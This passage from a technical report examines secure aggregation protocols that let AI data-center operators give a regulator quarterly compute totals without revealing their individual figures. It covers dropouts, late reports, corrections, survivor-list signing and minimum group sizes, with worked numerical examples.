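The colluders also need A's masked report, which only the aggregator has. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that participants who collude without the aggregator learn nothing about the others' data, whatever the threshold. The aggregator could safely publish the masked reports when the operators used plain pairwise masks, but it must stop doing so to keep this advantage over direct threshold sharing. The operators should also encrypt the reports they send it.

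### Why operators sign the survivor list

The either-or rule works only if all the operators have the same list. An aggregator that told them different things about who was missing could collect a mixture of shares that no single list would allow. Suppose all five operators have reported, the threshold is 3, and nobody signs anything. The aggregator sends out these lists:

| Operator | Names on the list it receives | Operators it believes are missing |
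|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, E | C, D |
| B | A, B, C | D, E |
| C | A, B, C | D, E |
| D | A, B, D | C, E |
| E | A, B, E | C, D |

Every list has three names, so each operator expects the total to combine at least three operators' figures and releases its shares. The aggregator receives at least three shares of the keys of C, D and E, and five shares of the self-masks of A and B. It can then remove every mask from A's and B's reports except the one they share, which cancels when it adds the reports. It learns the total for just two operators, A and B, which is 5,300 units.

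Signatures prevent this. Each operator signs only the list it received and releases nothing until it has seen three signatures on that list. No list in the table would get more than two. Two different lists would need six signatures, and there are only five operators.

At a threshold of 4, five honest operators are safe from this trick even without signatures if they reject lists with fewer than four names. Each would then accept at most one missing operator, and the aggregator needs answers from four operators to rebuild a single key.

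Bonawitz and colleagues leave out the signing round when they assume an honest-but-curious aggregator, because such an aggregator wouldn't send conflicting lists. Data-center operators may as well keep the round, since it also gives each of them a signed record of who was in the total.

Rajabi and Toorani use a related safeguard, in which participants sign messages confirming who took part and release shares only after enough acknowledgments. In their ten-hospital simulation, this and other checks on the server raised each hospital's computing time over 100 rounds from 0.93 to 1.62 seconds.

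### What dropouts cost in 2017

Bonawitz and colleagues measured how long the aggregator takes to recover from dropouts. They assumed the worst case, in which participants drop out after sharing their keys but before sending their data. Each participant contributed 100,000 numbers.

| Participants | Dropouts | Aggregator's computing time | Of which unmasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | none | 2.0 s | 1.3 s |
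| 500 | 10% | 62 s | 62 s |
| 500 | 30% | 143 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | none | 4.9 s | 3.3 s |
| 1,000 | 10% | 181 s | 179 s |
| 1,000 | 30% | 414 s | 412 s |

The time rises steeply because each missing participant shared a mask with every survivor, and the aggregator must regenerate all of those masks. With n participants and d dropouts, the aggregator generates n − d self-masks and d(n − d) pairwise masks. For 500 participants and 50 dropouts, that is 22,950 masks of 100,000 numbers each, or about 2.3 billion random numbers.

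The same work is trivial for compute reports. If ten operators each report four numbers and one drops out, the aggregator generates nine self-masks and nine pairwise masks, or 72 random numbers in all. The 2017 prototype rebuilt 500 self-mask seeds and expanded them into 50 million random numbers in 1.3 seconds. At that speed, generating 72 numbers takes about two millionths of a second. Rebuilding ten secrets from their shares takes longer, but probably only a few hundredths of a second.

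The operators' staff would notice the extra rounds far more. With plain pairwise masks, each operator sends two messages, a public key and a report. The full protocol requires five, and each round has to finish before the next can start. If every company allows one working day per round for approvals, a quarterly total takes five working days.

### Phoning the operator or starting again

Ten companies that report once a quarter can each name a contact person. If operator E's report is missing, the aggregator can call E's contact and wait a day, whereas nobody can call the owner of a phone that drops out of a 30-second run. Calling and waiting handles a crashed server or an absent employee without extra cryptography. But any operator can still block the total by refusing to report, so the group needs a deadline after which it goes ahead without the missing operator.

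A, B, C and D can go ahead by starting again. They create new keys, make six new masks among themselves and send new reports, which add up to 7,600. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, earlier networks based on Chaum's idea also had to restart from scratch after a single failure, which can take a lot of work. Restarting takes very little work when each report is four numbers long.

Restarts would also be fairly rare if operators were as reliable as their machines. When Bonawitz and colleagues ran their protocol between distant data centers, fewer than 1 percent of participants failed in each run. At a 1 percent failure rate, all ten operators would finish 90 percent of the time, so the group would need a restart about once every two and a half years. Legal reviews and staff holidays may well cause more delays than hardware, but a phone call can usually resolve those.

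The new keys are needed to keep E's late report private. If the four survivors kept their old masks and left out only the ones shared with E, A would send 42,923 instead of 26,229, and the difference is A's mask with E. The aggregator could find all four of E's masks this way, which would again make E's late report readable.

Even with new keys, E's figure can be exposed if its report from the abandoned run arrives. The five old reports then add up to 8,000, and subtracting the new total of 7,600 gives E's figure, 400. Before the others restart, E therefore has to confirm that it has deleted its old report and won't send it. This doesn't protect E if the report is already on its way.

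A self-mask would protect E here too, and a small group could use one without any threshold shares. Each operator would add a self-mask to its report and send the self-mask only after the aggregator had confirmed that every report was in. If a report was missing, nobody would send a self-mask, and the group would start again with new keys. E's late report would then be useless to the aggregator. One gap remains, because E might report on time and then send its self-mask after the others had given up and restarted. But each operator would send only three messages, and its lawyers wouldn't have to approve depositing secrets with competitors.

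For ten cooperative institutions, it seems enough to call the missing operator first and restart if necessary. The full protocol is better when the group doesn't want to depend on that operator's cooperation, or when restarts become frequent.

### Recovering the combined mask in one step

In the 2017 protocol, the aggregator rebuilds a secret for every operator, present or missing, although it needs only the sum of all the masks. *LightSecAgg* (So et al., 2021) recovers this sum directly.

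Each operator draws a single mask on its own, without pairing with another operator, and gives every other operator a share of it. It then sends the aggregator its figure plus the mask. Once the aggregator announces which operators it will count, each remaining operator adds up its shares of those operators' masks and sends back the sum. Adding shares of several masks gives a share of their total, so the aggregator can rebuild the combined mask without learning any individual one.

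Suppose the self-masks in the earlier table were the only masks. A, B, C and D would report 55,518, 11,576, 73,305 and 39,164, which add up to 79,560 after wrapping. Their masks add up to 71,960, and subtracting that gives 7,600.

In an example from So and colleagues, the first of three participants drops out. Each participant draws a mask z and a random number n, and the three shares are −z + n, 2z + n and z + n. A single share reveals nothing about z because n hides it. The second and third participants each add up the shares they hold of their own two masks, and the difference between their totals is the sum of those masks.

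A late report from E is harmless here because the survivors never released anything about E's mask. But they must answer only once per run. If they answered for A to D and then again for A to E, the aggregator could subtract one combined mask from the other to get E's mask. A signed list is therefore still useful if the aggregator might be dishonest.

In tests by So and colleagues, training four image-recognition models with up to 200 participants took 3.4 to 12.7 times as long with the 2017 protocol as with theirs, depending on the model. That advantage comes from long inputs and many dropouts, so it is little evidence of how the protocols would compare on compute reports. A better reason for ten operators to prefer this design is that it is simpler, with only one kind of mask and one kind of share.

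With so few numbers, the operators could also secret-share their figures directly. Secret-sharing the masks instead lets them exchange the shares before the quarter ends, and t colluding operators still need the aggregator's help to read a report.

### One message from each participant

All the masking protocols so far require operators to take part in another step after reporting if the total is to be recovered when someone drops out. Researchers have since tried to design protocols in which each participant sends only one message. Without a second step, however, an aggregator colluding with a few participants could repeatedly compute the total with different inputs until it had worked out everyone else's. Cryptographers call this a residual attack.

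*OPA* (One-shot Private Aggregation; Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) handles dropouts with a temporary committee. Each participant sends the aggregator its masked data, along with shares of its mask's seed encrypted for the committee members. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the aggregator one number. The aggregator uses these numbers to rebuild the sum of the seeds, which it expands into the combined mask. A participant that never sends its message is not included in the total.

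Ordinary seeds wouldn't work, because the mask generated from the sum of two seeds is unrelated to the sum of their masks. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of cryptographic methods for joint machine learning, describes masks generated with a public table of numbers so that the sum of the secret keys is enough to remove the sum of the masks. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou use generators with a similar property. The mask generated from the summed keys can differ slightly from the sum of the masks, so participants have to encode their data to absorb the error. With 1,000 participants, the aggregator's computation took 0.31 seconds.

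Operators with only four numbers each don't need special generators, because they can secret-share the masks directly. Each operator would send its masked figures to the aggregator and shares of its masks to a committee of several outside bodies, and could then go offline. This is much like the Boston wage study, except that the committee replaces the analyst who held all the masks.

One-shot Private Aggregation, however, requires that fewer than a third of the committee's members be dishonest or missing. A committee of three could therefore tolerate no such members, and a committee of four could tolerate one.

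A protocol that needs only one upload from each participant can still be vulnerable to dropouts. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (Emmaka and Tran, 2025) combines encryption with pairwise masks so that small devices upload only once per round, with each upload about 12 times the size of the original data. But pairwise masks cancel only if both partners' uploads arrive, and the protocol's setup step assumes that every participant is available.

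The committee protocol of Mehmood and colleagues has no masks to recover, but it creates heavy traffic for large models. In their most demanding case, each committee member would download more than 12 gigabytes per round, compared with about 32 megabytes in One-shot Private Aggregation. When each operator reports only four numbers, the difference is a few bytes.

Threshold shares limit all of these designs: the number of dropouts tolerated plus the number of colluders tolerated can be at most n − 1. The protocol by So and colleagues provably reaches this limit. *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (2026) shows that when users report through relays, a secure sum is possible only if the surviving users outnumber the colluders the system must withstand. The results in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*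 (2026) are subject to the same bound.

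## Late reports, corrections and second totals

An operator may still send its report after the others have given up on receiving it. The aggregator can safely count this late report only if it could not already compute a total without that operator. Once it can compute that first total, the total is effectively released, even if nobody has announced it.

### What the aggregator can do with a late report

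A late report does no harm while the list of counted operators is still open. If the operators use two servers, each server adds its share of E's figure to the rest. If they share figures directly, each operator includes its share of E's figure in its partial sum. With plain pairwise masks, the other four reports add up to a meaningless 26,692 until E's 81,311 arrives and brings the sum to 8,000.

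Suppose the aggregator has closed the list with only A, B, C and D on it, but can't yet compute their total. Two servers can still add E, even if Server 1 has already sent the regulator its sum for the four, 18,436. Server 1 can then send its sum for all five, 78,975, because the two sums differ only by one of E's random shares. Server 2 must then send only its sum for all five. If both servers sent both sums, the regulator could compute both totals.

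With direct threshold sharing, each operator should publish only one partial sum per quarter. If A has already published its partial sum without E, 12,341, it can stay silent while B, C and D publish theirs with E included. If A, B and C each published both versions, A's two numbers would differ by 15,550, which is its share of E's figure. At a threshold of 3, the three differences are enough to recover the figure:

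3 × 15,550 − 3 × 69,661 + 62,730 = −99,603,

which wraps to 400.

In the full masking protocol, the aggregator should leave E out once the operators have signed the list. A single operator can't tell whether enough others have already released their shares to unmask the first total, so restarting to include E might produce a second total. E's self-mask keeps its late report unreadable.

Once the total is out, E's report should be held for another quarter or left unused, but the methods differ in how easily someone could break this rule. Two servers that kept E's shares could add them at any time without asking the operators. With direct sharing, any three operators holding E's shares could do it. With masks, the aggregator can't use E's old report. All five operators would have to make new masks and report again, so any one of them could prevent a second total by refusing.

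### Subtracting one total from another

The first total, without E, is 7,600. The second, with E, is 8,000. Anyone who sees both learns that E's figure is 400.

Better cryptography can't prevent this leak, because both totals are legitimate outputs. A trusted accountant who announced 7,600 on Monday and 8,000 on Friday would reveal the same information. The leak harms only the late operator, which can protect itself by not sending its report, unless the law requires one.

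*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in federated learning, where the participating devices change from round to round. If devices 1, 2 and 3 take part in one round and only 1 and 2 in the next, the server can estimate device 3's data by subtraction. Three totals can expose three participants at once. If A and B together did 5,300 units, B and C 3,500, and A and C 4,600, then A did (5,300 + 4,600 − 3,500) ÷ 2 = 3,200, B did 2,100 and C did 1,400. The paper finds that a server that picks participants at random can work out every device's data after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of devices.

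Their worst case is data that stays the same between rounds. Two totals for the same quarter always meet that condition, so the subtraction is exact. Totals for different quarters are safer. Suppose A's figure rises to 4,100 in the second quarter, E doesn't report, and the others don't change. The total goes from 8,000 with E to 8,500 without it, and the difference reveals little about E's figure because it also includes A's growth.

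Two regulators could cause the same leak by each publishing a single total. If a national regulator closes its list on Friday and an international body closes its own on Monday, one may publish 7,600 and the other 8,000. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) prevents a similar overlap between several aggregators' sums with a public shuffling rule that assigns each participant to one aggregator per round. Five operators are too few to divide this way, so they would do better to produce one total and give it to both bodies.

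### Corrections

A correction reveals the size of the error to the regulator. If B corrects its report from 2,100 units to 2,250, the total rises from 8,000 to 8,150. The regulator knows that B sent a new report, so it learns that B was wrong by 150. This may be harmless if B made a rounding mistake, but if B had left out a whole data center, the regulator learns that data center's output.

Some corrections reveal the entire figure. Suppose E typed 4,000 instead of 400, so the first total was 11,600 and the corrected one is 8,000. Anyone who guesses that E added a zero can divide the difference, 3,600, by 9 to get 400.

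With secret sharing, an operator can easily correct a figure before the total is released. B splits 2,250 into fresh random shares, and the holders replace the old ones, much as Boston employers could resubmit until their session closed. All the holders have to use the same version, so the list of counted operators should also record which version of each report to use.

Even if B corrects its report early, reusing its masks and self-mask would let the aggregator compare the two reports and see the difference of 150. To keep the correction private, the group has to start a new run with new masks before anyone releases what the aggregator needs to unmask the old run.

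### Two late operators

Suppose D and E are both late. The first total is 6,700 and the second is 8,000, so outsiders learn only that D's and E's figures add up to 1,300 units. But D can subtract its own 900 to get E's 400, and E can work out D's figure the same way. If three operators are late, each learns the sum of the other two, and any two of them can pool their figures to get the third's.

Adding two late figures gives a large operator little protection, even from outsiders. If A and E reported late, the difference between the two totals would be 3,600, and anyone who knew that E was small would have a good estimate of A's figure.

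The remedy proposed by So and colleagues is to sort participants into fixed batches whose members take part together or not at all. With batches of two, no combination of totals can isolate a single participant. If each of ten operators has a 95 percent chance of reporting on time, the total includes 9.5 of them on average without batches and about 9 with pairs, because a late operator's partner is also left out. The partners could still work out each other's figures from a second total, so pairing seems a poor fit for direct competitors.

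### Deadlines, carrying forward and estimates

The simplest remedy is a fixed deadline followed by a grace period, during which nobody releases anything. Ma and colleagues point out that a longer timeout leaves fewer dropouts. Their example is one second, but a regulator waiting for a quarterly figure can allow a week or two. A longer wait delays the total for everyone. The operators should fix the deadline and the end of the grace period in advance, because an aggregator that could choose them might close the list just before E's report arrived and then offer to reopen it.

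The safest rule is to publish one total for each quarter after the grace period and never issue a second for that quarter. The table shows the published figures under this rule if E missed the first quarter and reported on time in the second, when A's figure is 4,100, E's is 250 and the others are unchanged.

| Rule | First quarter | Second quarter | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on time | 8,000 | 8,750 | 9% |
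| Leave out the late figure | 7,600 | 8,750 | 15% |
| Carry it into the next quarter | 7,600 | 9,150 | 20% |
| Add a public estimate of 450 | 8,050 | 8,750 | 9% |

Leaving E out makes the first total 5 percent too low. The missing 400 units are 4 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for four training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. A regulator that compares use with capacity can leave E's chips out of the capacity figure too, but then the check doesn't cover E.

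If E carries its late figure forward, it reports 650 in the second quarter. The two published totals still add up to the correct 16,750, but growth between them appears more than twice as fast as it was. A carried figure can also exceed a cap designed for one quarter, since two quarters at 15,400 units come to 30,800, above the example's cap of 20,000. Operators should not put carried figures in a separate category, because if only E were late, that category's total would reveal E's figure.

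To keep the quarterly totals comparable, the regulator could estimate E's compute from public information about its chips and publish 7,600 plus 450, marked as an estimate. This reveals nothing new about E as long as the regulator doesn't use E's confidential reports and never replaces the estimate with the true figure. Here the published total would be off by 50 units, but a bad estimate of a large operator's compute could be off by thousands.

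The group could also allow a revised total only when several operators are late or have corrections. Statistical offices routinely revise their totals as more responses arrive, but they usually have many respondents. If each of ten operators independently had a 5 percent chance of being late each quarter, at least one would be late in 40 percent of quarters, and three or more in about 1 percent. A rule requiring three late operators would permit a revision about once in 22 years.

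Saving up revisions for an annual total can still reveal one operator's figure. The annual total minus the four quarterly totals equals the year's late figures and corrections, so if E's late report was the only revision, the difference is E's 400. Having everyone else submit a correction of zero wouldn't help, because the total would still change by 400. The group would have to wait until several operators had late figures or corrections to add.

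For a small group, a generous grace period and a single total seem best, with a public estimate for any operator still missing. Carrying a late figure forward makes more sense if the regulator cares about compute accumulated over several years.

### The Distributed Aggregation Protocol's rules

The Distributed Aggregation Protocol, the draft internet standard for two servers, also forbids second totals. In the October 2026 draft, Geoghegan and colleagues allow the servers to release the result for each batch (a group of reports counted together) only once. After that, the servers must reject any new report for the batch, because comparing a new result with the old one could reveal the added data. Earlier versions allowed a batch's result to be collected several times, but version 11 removed this option.

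The servers can sort reports into batches by when each operator created its report. If the regulator has already collected the total for reports created from April 1 to 10, the servers reject a report that E created on April 9 but uploaded on April 12. They also refuse any request that overlaps a collected period, so the regulator can't get 8,000 by asking for April 1 to 12. If E creates a new report on April 12, it can count toward the next batch, provided that batch starts on April 11, which would carry E's figure forward automatically.

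Each server checks these rules itself, so one honest server is enough to block a second total. Before releasing a result, the servers also compare the number of reports and a checksum of the report identifiers, which should expose any difference between their lists. The regulator can safely repeat an identical request if the first answer got lost, because it gets the existing result again.

The draft handles corrections badly. Every report has a random identifier, and the servers discard a second report that reuses it. A report with a new identifier doesn't replace the old one, because a server can't remove a share once it has added it to a batch. If B sent a second report of 2,250, the servers might count both, which would raise the total to 10,250. B could instead send a report of 150, the missing amount. But if the servers accept only figures from 0 to 20,000, B can't correct a figure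 downward, because that would require a negative report.

These rules suit surveys of millions of devices. The draft doesn't require clients to retry failed uploads, because the result combines so many reports. But with only five operators, losing A's report would remove 40 percent of the total. The operators should therefore confirm that both servers have every report, and have the servers wait until the grace period ends before adding them.

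Geoghegan and colleagues say the rules may be safe to relax if the servers add random noise to the results. They recommend that every party explicitly agree to any such change. Noise is a poor substitute for the rules in a group of five. Noise large enough to hide whether A was in a total would have to be comparable to A's 3,200 units, which would make a total of 8,000 nearly useless.

### A new key for the recovered operator

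If the aggregator rebuilt E's masking key to finish the first quarter, E needs a new key before it takes part again. If E kept the old key, the aggregator could generate all of E's pairwise masks in the second quarter, get E's self-mask from the other operators as usual, and read E's figure of 250.

Ma and colleagues describe this attack and explain that deriving new masks for each round doesn't stop it. If the operators derive them by hashing their shared secrets with the label "second quarter", an aggregator that knows the secrets can compute the same masks.

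E only needs a new masking key pair to stop the attack, because the secret two operators share changes if either of them changes its key. E signs the new public key and deposits shares of the new private key before it reports. It can keep its signing key, because the aggregator never rebuilt that one. If every operator already renews its masking key each quarter, E must take an extra new key only if the group repeats the run within the same quarter.

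Some protocols avoid the problem by never letting the aggregator rebuild a long-term key. In *AHSecAgg and TSKG* (2023), participants share their initial keys once and derive a temporary key for each sum, and the server can rebuild only the temporary key. Capano and colleagues survey another design with a separate key for each round. In the protocol by Ma and colleagues, a small committee helps the server recover the individual mask seeds it needs for the current round. These designs save repeated work in training runs with hundreds or thousands of rounds, but they would save data-center operators only one exchange of keys per quarter.

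New keys don't protect E from a request about an old quarter. Ma and colleagues consider a dishonest server that requests one kind of mask in one round and the other kind in a later round. Here, the aggregator would rebuild E's key in the first quarter, receive E's late masked report of 41,425, and request E's old self-mask three months later. If enough operators answered, it could recover E's actual figure, 400. Operators should therefore delete their shares of a quarter's keys and self-masks once its total is published, and label every share with its quarter so that their software can reject old requests.

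### Masks from different rounds

With pairwise masks, the aggregator can't add E's late masked report to the next quarter's reports, because masks from different quarters don't cancel. Suppose A and E share the mask 83,309 in the first quarter and 20,000 in the second. E's late report subtracts 83,309, but A's new report adds 20,000, which leaves a difference of 63,309 in the sum. E's masks with B, C and D leave similar differences.

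Designers of asynchronous federated learning, in which fast devices don't wait for slow ones, faced the same problem. In one variant, the server stores updates in a buffer and combines them once it has a set number, even if they come from different rounds, so their masks may not cancel. Güler and colleagues (2021) explain in *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* that two devices can't fix this by agreeing on a common mask in advance, because they don't know how late each of them will be. An earlier system, FedBuff, keeps the buffer inside trusted hardware instead, but such hardware has limited memory.

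So and colleagues adapt their protocol in which each participant draws its own mask and gives the others shares of it. In the adapted version, shares of masks from different rounds can still be added. Suppose the aggregator kept E's first-quarter report, protected only by such a mask, and nobody had yet helped remove that mask. In the second quarter, the aggregator could add this report to the five new ones, and the operators would add up their shares of all six masks. The total would be 9,150. E can get the same total more easily by adding its late figure, 400, to its next one.

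*Buffered Asynchronous Secure Aggregation for Cross-Device Federated Learning* (Wang, Yang and Li, 2024) describes a protocol that keeps pairwise masks but lets participants arrive one at a time. With three places in the buffer, it works as follows.

1. The first participant creates one mask for the second place and one for the third, adds both to its data, and leaves their encrypted seeds with the server.
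2. The second participant decrypts the seed meant for its place and subtracts that mask. It then adds a new mask for the third place and leaves the encrypted seed.
3. The third participant decrypts the two seeds meant for it and subtracts both masks, so everything cancels.

Each participant needs only one visit, and nobody has to know in advance who will come next. The encryption depends on a trusted authority that issues the key for each place. If this authority colluded with the server, they could decrypt all the seeds and read every report. If the authority is honest and everyone follows the protocol, a buffer of K participants protects the others even if K − 2 of them collude with the server.

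In One-shot Private Aggregation, the committee protocol in which each participant sends a single message, the server also doesn't have to wait for everyone. According to Mehmood and colleagues, it can recover a sum as soon as it has enough messages from participants and committee members.

These schemes suit training because one phone's update is about as useful as another's, but a regulator wants the figures of five specific companies for a specific quarter. If the buffer held five reports, Wang and colleagues' protocol would wait indefinitely for operator E. If it held four, the protocol would produce a total for whichever four operators reported first, and E's report would stay in the next buffer until three more arrived.

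## How few operators the scheme can work with

If only operator A reports, the total is A's figure. If A and B report and the regulator publishes their total of 5,300 units, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. In a larger group, all the operators but one can combine their figures and subtract them from the published total to get the last operator's figure, whatever protocol the group uses.

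Every total should therefore include figures from at least two honest operators, meaning ones that keep what they know to themselves. Someone who subtracts all the other figures from the total then learns the sum of those two operators' figures, but not either figure on its own.

### Who sees the total

Two operators are enough if only the regulator sees the total and neither operator shares its figure. The regulator learns that A and B together did 5,300 units, and the operators learn nothing about each other. If the regulator publishes the total, the group needs at least three members, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. If c operators collude and know the total, the group needs at least c + 2 members.

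Bonawitz and colleagues prove that participants can't learn anything by colluding without the aggregator, but their proof assumes that the participants never see the total. It therefore doesn't apply when a regulator publishes its statistics.

An operator can weaken the other members' privacy without breaking any rule. If E has told its investors how much compute it used, or the regulator has inspected E's records, anyone who knows E's figure can subtract it from the total, just as if E had joined the colluders. When the operators choose c, they should count members whose figures an attacker may already know.

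The scheme needs at least two honest operators. Relying on only two calls for extra caution if one is far larger than the other, because their combined figure is then close to the larger one's.

### Minimum sizes for the full masking protocol

Dropouts can leave too few honest operators in the total. Suppose the group of five has a threshold of 4, and B, C and D collude with the aggregator. If everyone reports, they learn only that A and E did 3,600 units together. If E drops out before reporting, the total is 7,600, and they can subtract their own 4,400 to get A's figure, 3,200.

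Suppose n operators start the protocol, up to c of them collude with the aggregator, and up to d drop out. The smallest safe group size follows from two conditions that the threshold t must satisfy.

1. At least t operators must still be there at the end to unmask the total, so t can be at most n − d.
2. The protocol goes ahead with as few as t reports, and c of those may come from colluders. To guarantee two honest figures in the total, t must be at least c + 2.

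Some value of t satisfies both conditions only if c + 2 is no larger than n − d, so

n ≥ c + d + 2.

This is enough if the aggregator is honest but curious. For that case, the proof by Bonawitz and colleagues requires only fewer than t colluders, which would allow t = c + 1. At that threshold, the colluders can't rebuild anyone's key, but the total may contain only one honest operator's figure, as it did when E dropped out.

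If the threshold is too low, signatures don't stop an aggregator from sending operators conflicting survivor lists. Suppose A, B, C and D all report, with a threshold of 2. The aggregator tells A and B that C and D are missing, and tells C and D that A and B are missing. Each list gets the two signatures it needs, so the aggregator collects two shares of every key and every self-mask. It can then read all four figures without colluding with any operator.

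The threshold therefore has to be too high for two lists to pass. Each of the n − c honest operators signs one list, but the c colluders can sign both. That makes at most

(n − c) + 2c = n + c

signatures, while two lists need 2t. The attack fails if 2t > n + c, which is the condition that Bonawitz and colleagues give in their theorem for a cheating aggregator. Since t can be at most n − d, the group must satisfy 2(n − d) > n + c, which simplifies to n ≥ c + 2d + 1. The total still needs two honest figures, so n must be at least the larger of c + 2d + 1 and c + d + 2.

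The table gives the smallest group for each case and the only threshold that works at that size.

| Colluders (c) | Dropouts (d) | Smallest group, honest-but-curious aggregator | Threshold | Smallest group, cheating aggregator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
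| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The rows without colluders are suitable only if the operators never see the total. If the total is published, the safest starting point is c = 1.

Protecting against a cheating aggregator requires no extra operators if the group plans for at most one dropout. If it plans for d dropouts, where d is greater than one, it needs d − 1 extra operators. The five example operators, with their threshold of 4, can withstand two colluders and one dropout even if the aggregator cheats.

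Larger groups have a choice of thresholds. Ten operators that want to tolerate two colluders and two dropouts can use any threshold from 4 to 8 with an honest-but-curious aggregator, but only 7 or 8 with an aggregator that may cheat. At 7 the group could tolerate a third dropout, and at 8 it could tolerate more than two colluders.

Bonawitz and colleagues give two simpler rules for choosing the threshold t. If no participant colludes with the server, they set t just above n/2. With five operators, t is 3 and up to two can drop out, as in the table. If participants may collude with the server, they set t just above 2n/3, which tolerates fewer than a third of participants colluding and fewer than a third dropping out.

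The two-thirds rule matches the formula exactly for groups of four, seven or ten, which can withstand one, two or three colluders and the same number of dropouts. At other sizes, rounding makes the rule inexact. For six operators, it gives a threshold of 5, with stated protection against one colluder and one dropout. By the theorem, a threshold of 5 withstands three colluders and one dropout, while a threshold of 4 withstands one colluder and two dropouts. Rounding hardly matters for hundreds of phones, but a small group should choose its threshold based on how many colluders and dropouts it expects.

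### A limit on who can be missing at unmasking

No protocol can remove the trade-off between tolerating colluders and tolerating dropouts. In *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (October 2026), Zhu, Wan and Caire consider N users, up to T of whom may pool what they know with an honest-but-curious server. They prove that at most N − T − 1 users can be missing when the server removes the masks.

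At least T + 1 users must respond, so that unmasking a total always requires an answer from at least one honest user. If the scheme allowed N − T users to be missing, answers from the remaining T would be enough. Those T could all be colluders, who could work out the answers from what they already know and unmask a total without any honest user's help.

In their worked case, N is 5 and T is 2, so two users can be missing and three must answer. Suppose the users are operators A to E, and C and D fail to report. The aggregator receives masked figures from A, B and E, whose total is 5,700. Any three of the five operators can then help remove the masks, including C and D if they are back online. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, only operators that reported can help.

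Operators also send shorter answers when more of them respond. If each mask is six numbers long, an operator sends two numbers when all five answer, three when one is missing and six when two are missing. That could save a lot of traffic when training large models, but very little for compute reports.

The limit of N − T − 1 is one higher than the number of dropouts the table allows, because an operator that is missing only at unmasking has already reported, so its figure still counts. The total leaves out any operator that never reports. If A and B are the two colluders in the worked case, they can subtract their own 5,300 from the total of 5,700 to get E's figure, 400. The scheme's definition of security permits this, because it allows the server and its colluders to learn anything that follows from the total.

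The scheme works even when only one report arrives. If four of the five operators fail to report but at least three come back to help with unmasking, the aggregator's "total" is the fifth operator's figure. That operator has no privacy, even though the proof is still correct.

### The minimum count

The operators therefore need a rule that no total is released unless it includes a minimum number of operators. The minimum should be c + 2, so that every total contains at least two honest figures. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol enforces this automatically if its threshold t is at least c + 2, because the run ends if fewer than t reports arrive. With the scheme of Zhu, Wan and Caire, each operator's software would have to refuse to help unmask any list with fewer than c + 2 names.

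The server-based version also needs a separate rule. Lapets and colleagues designed their system so that nobody had to know in advance how many employers would contribute. The c + 2d + 1 condition doesn't apply because there is no threshold among the contributors, but the group still has to start with at least c + d + 2 operators for the total to include two honest figures.

The Boston study's minimum of five protects against three colluding contributors, but with only five operators, one missing report would block the total. A minimum of four allows one missing report and still protects against two colluding contributors. Each server should enforce the minimum itself.

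Even when the list has enough operators, the total for a single category can reveal one operator's figure. If everyone knows that only A and B trained models this quarter, each can subtract its own figure from the published training total to get the other's, even though all five operators are on the list. The aggregator can't check for this, because it can't distinguish a masked zero from any other masked number. The operators should therefore choose categories in which they expect at least c + 2 of them to be active, and merge any that would have fewer.

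The count should also be of independent companies. Otherwise an operator could satisfy it by reporting under several names.

### How many large operators there are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These five could use the full masking protocol with a threshold of 4, which would withstand two colluders and one dropout.

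Adding two companies would make the group noticeably more robust. One candidate is xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired. Epoch AI describes xAI as having been the only major company focused purely on developing AI that owned most of the compute it used. Another is CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents chips to OpenAI and Meta. Seven operators with a threshold of 5 could withstand two colluders and two dropouts even if the aggregator cheated. If each operator has the 95 percent chance of finishing assumed earlier, seven operators would produce a total 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for five.

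A US regulator could cover much of the world's AI compute without foreign help. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. These shares are based on where the chips are, and the 71 percent is based on who owns them, so a US total would need a rule for American companies' data centers abroad.

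A Chinese regulator might have a smaller group to work with. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* lists three Chinese companies, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, among those with the most data-center capacity after Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The ranking covers all large data centers, not only those for AI. If these three were the only members, they could withstand one colluder but no dropouts. If each again had a 95 percent chance of finishing, they would get a total 86 percent of the time.

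An international total over these three and the five American companies would have eight members. The Chinese companies might worry that the US government could compel all five American ones to disclose their figures and secrets, so they would have to assume c = 5. To tolerate one dropout as well, the group needs 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 members, exactly as many as it has, and a threshold of 7. If one Chinese company dropped out, the American side could learn only the sum of the other two. If two or more operators dropped out, which would happen about 6 percent of the time, there would be no total.

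There are more large operators than these eight. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* covers 21 major cloud and internet companies. If all of them took part with a threshold of 15, the group could withstand eight colluders and six dropouts. But the 21 companies are not all under the same government, and some may run few AI chips.

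### Ways to enlarge the group

Smaller cloud companies are the best candidates to add to the scheme. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts the 2025 revenue of neoclouds, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, at more than $25 billion. Each independent company adds a figure that its competitors don't know, an honest signature, and another holder of secret shares.

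Some neoclouds would add less protection than others. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies, and if it were a neocloud's main customer, it could estimate most of that neocloud's figure from its own bills.

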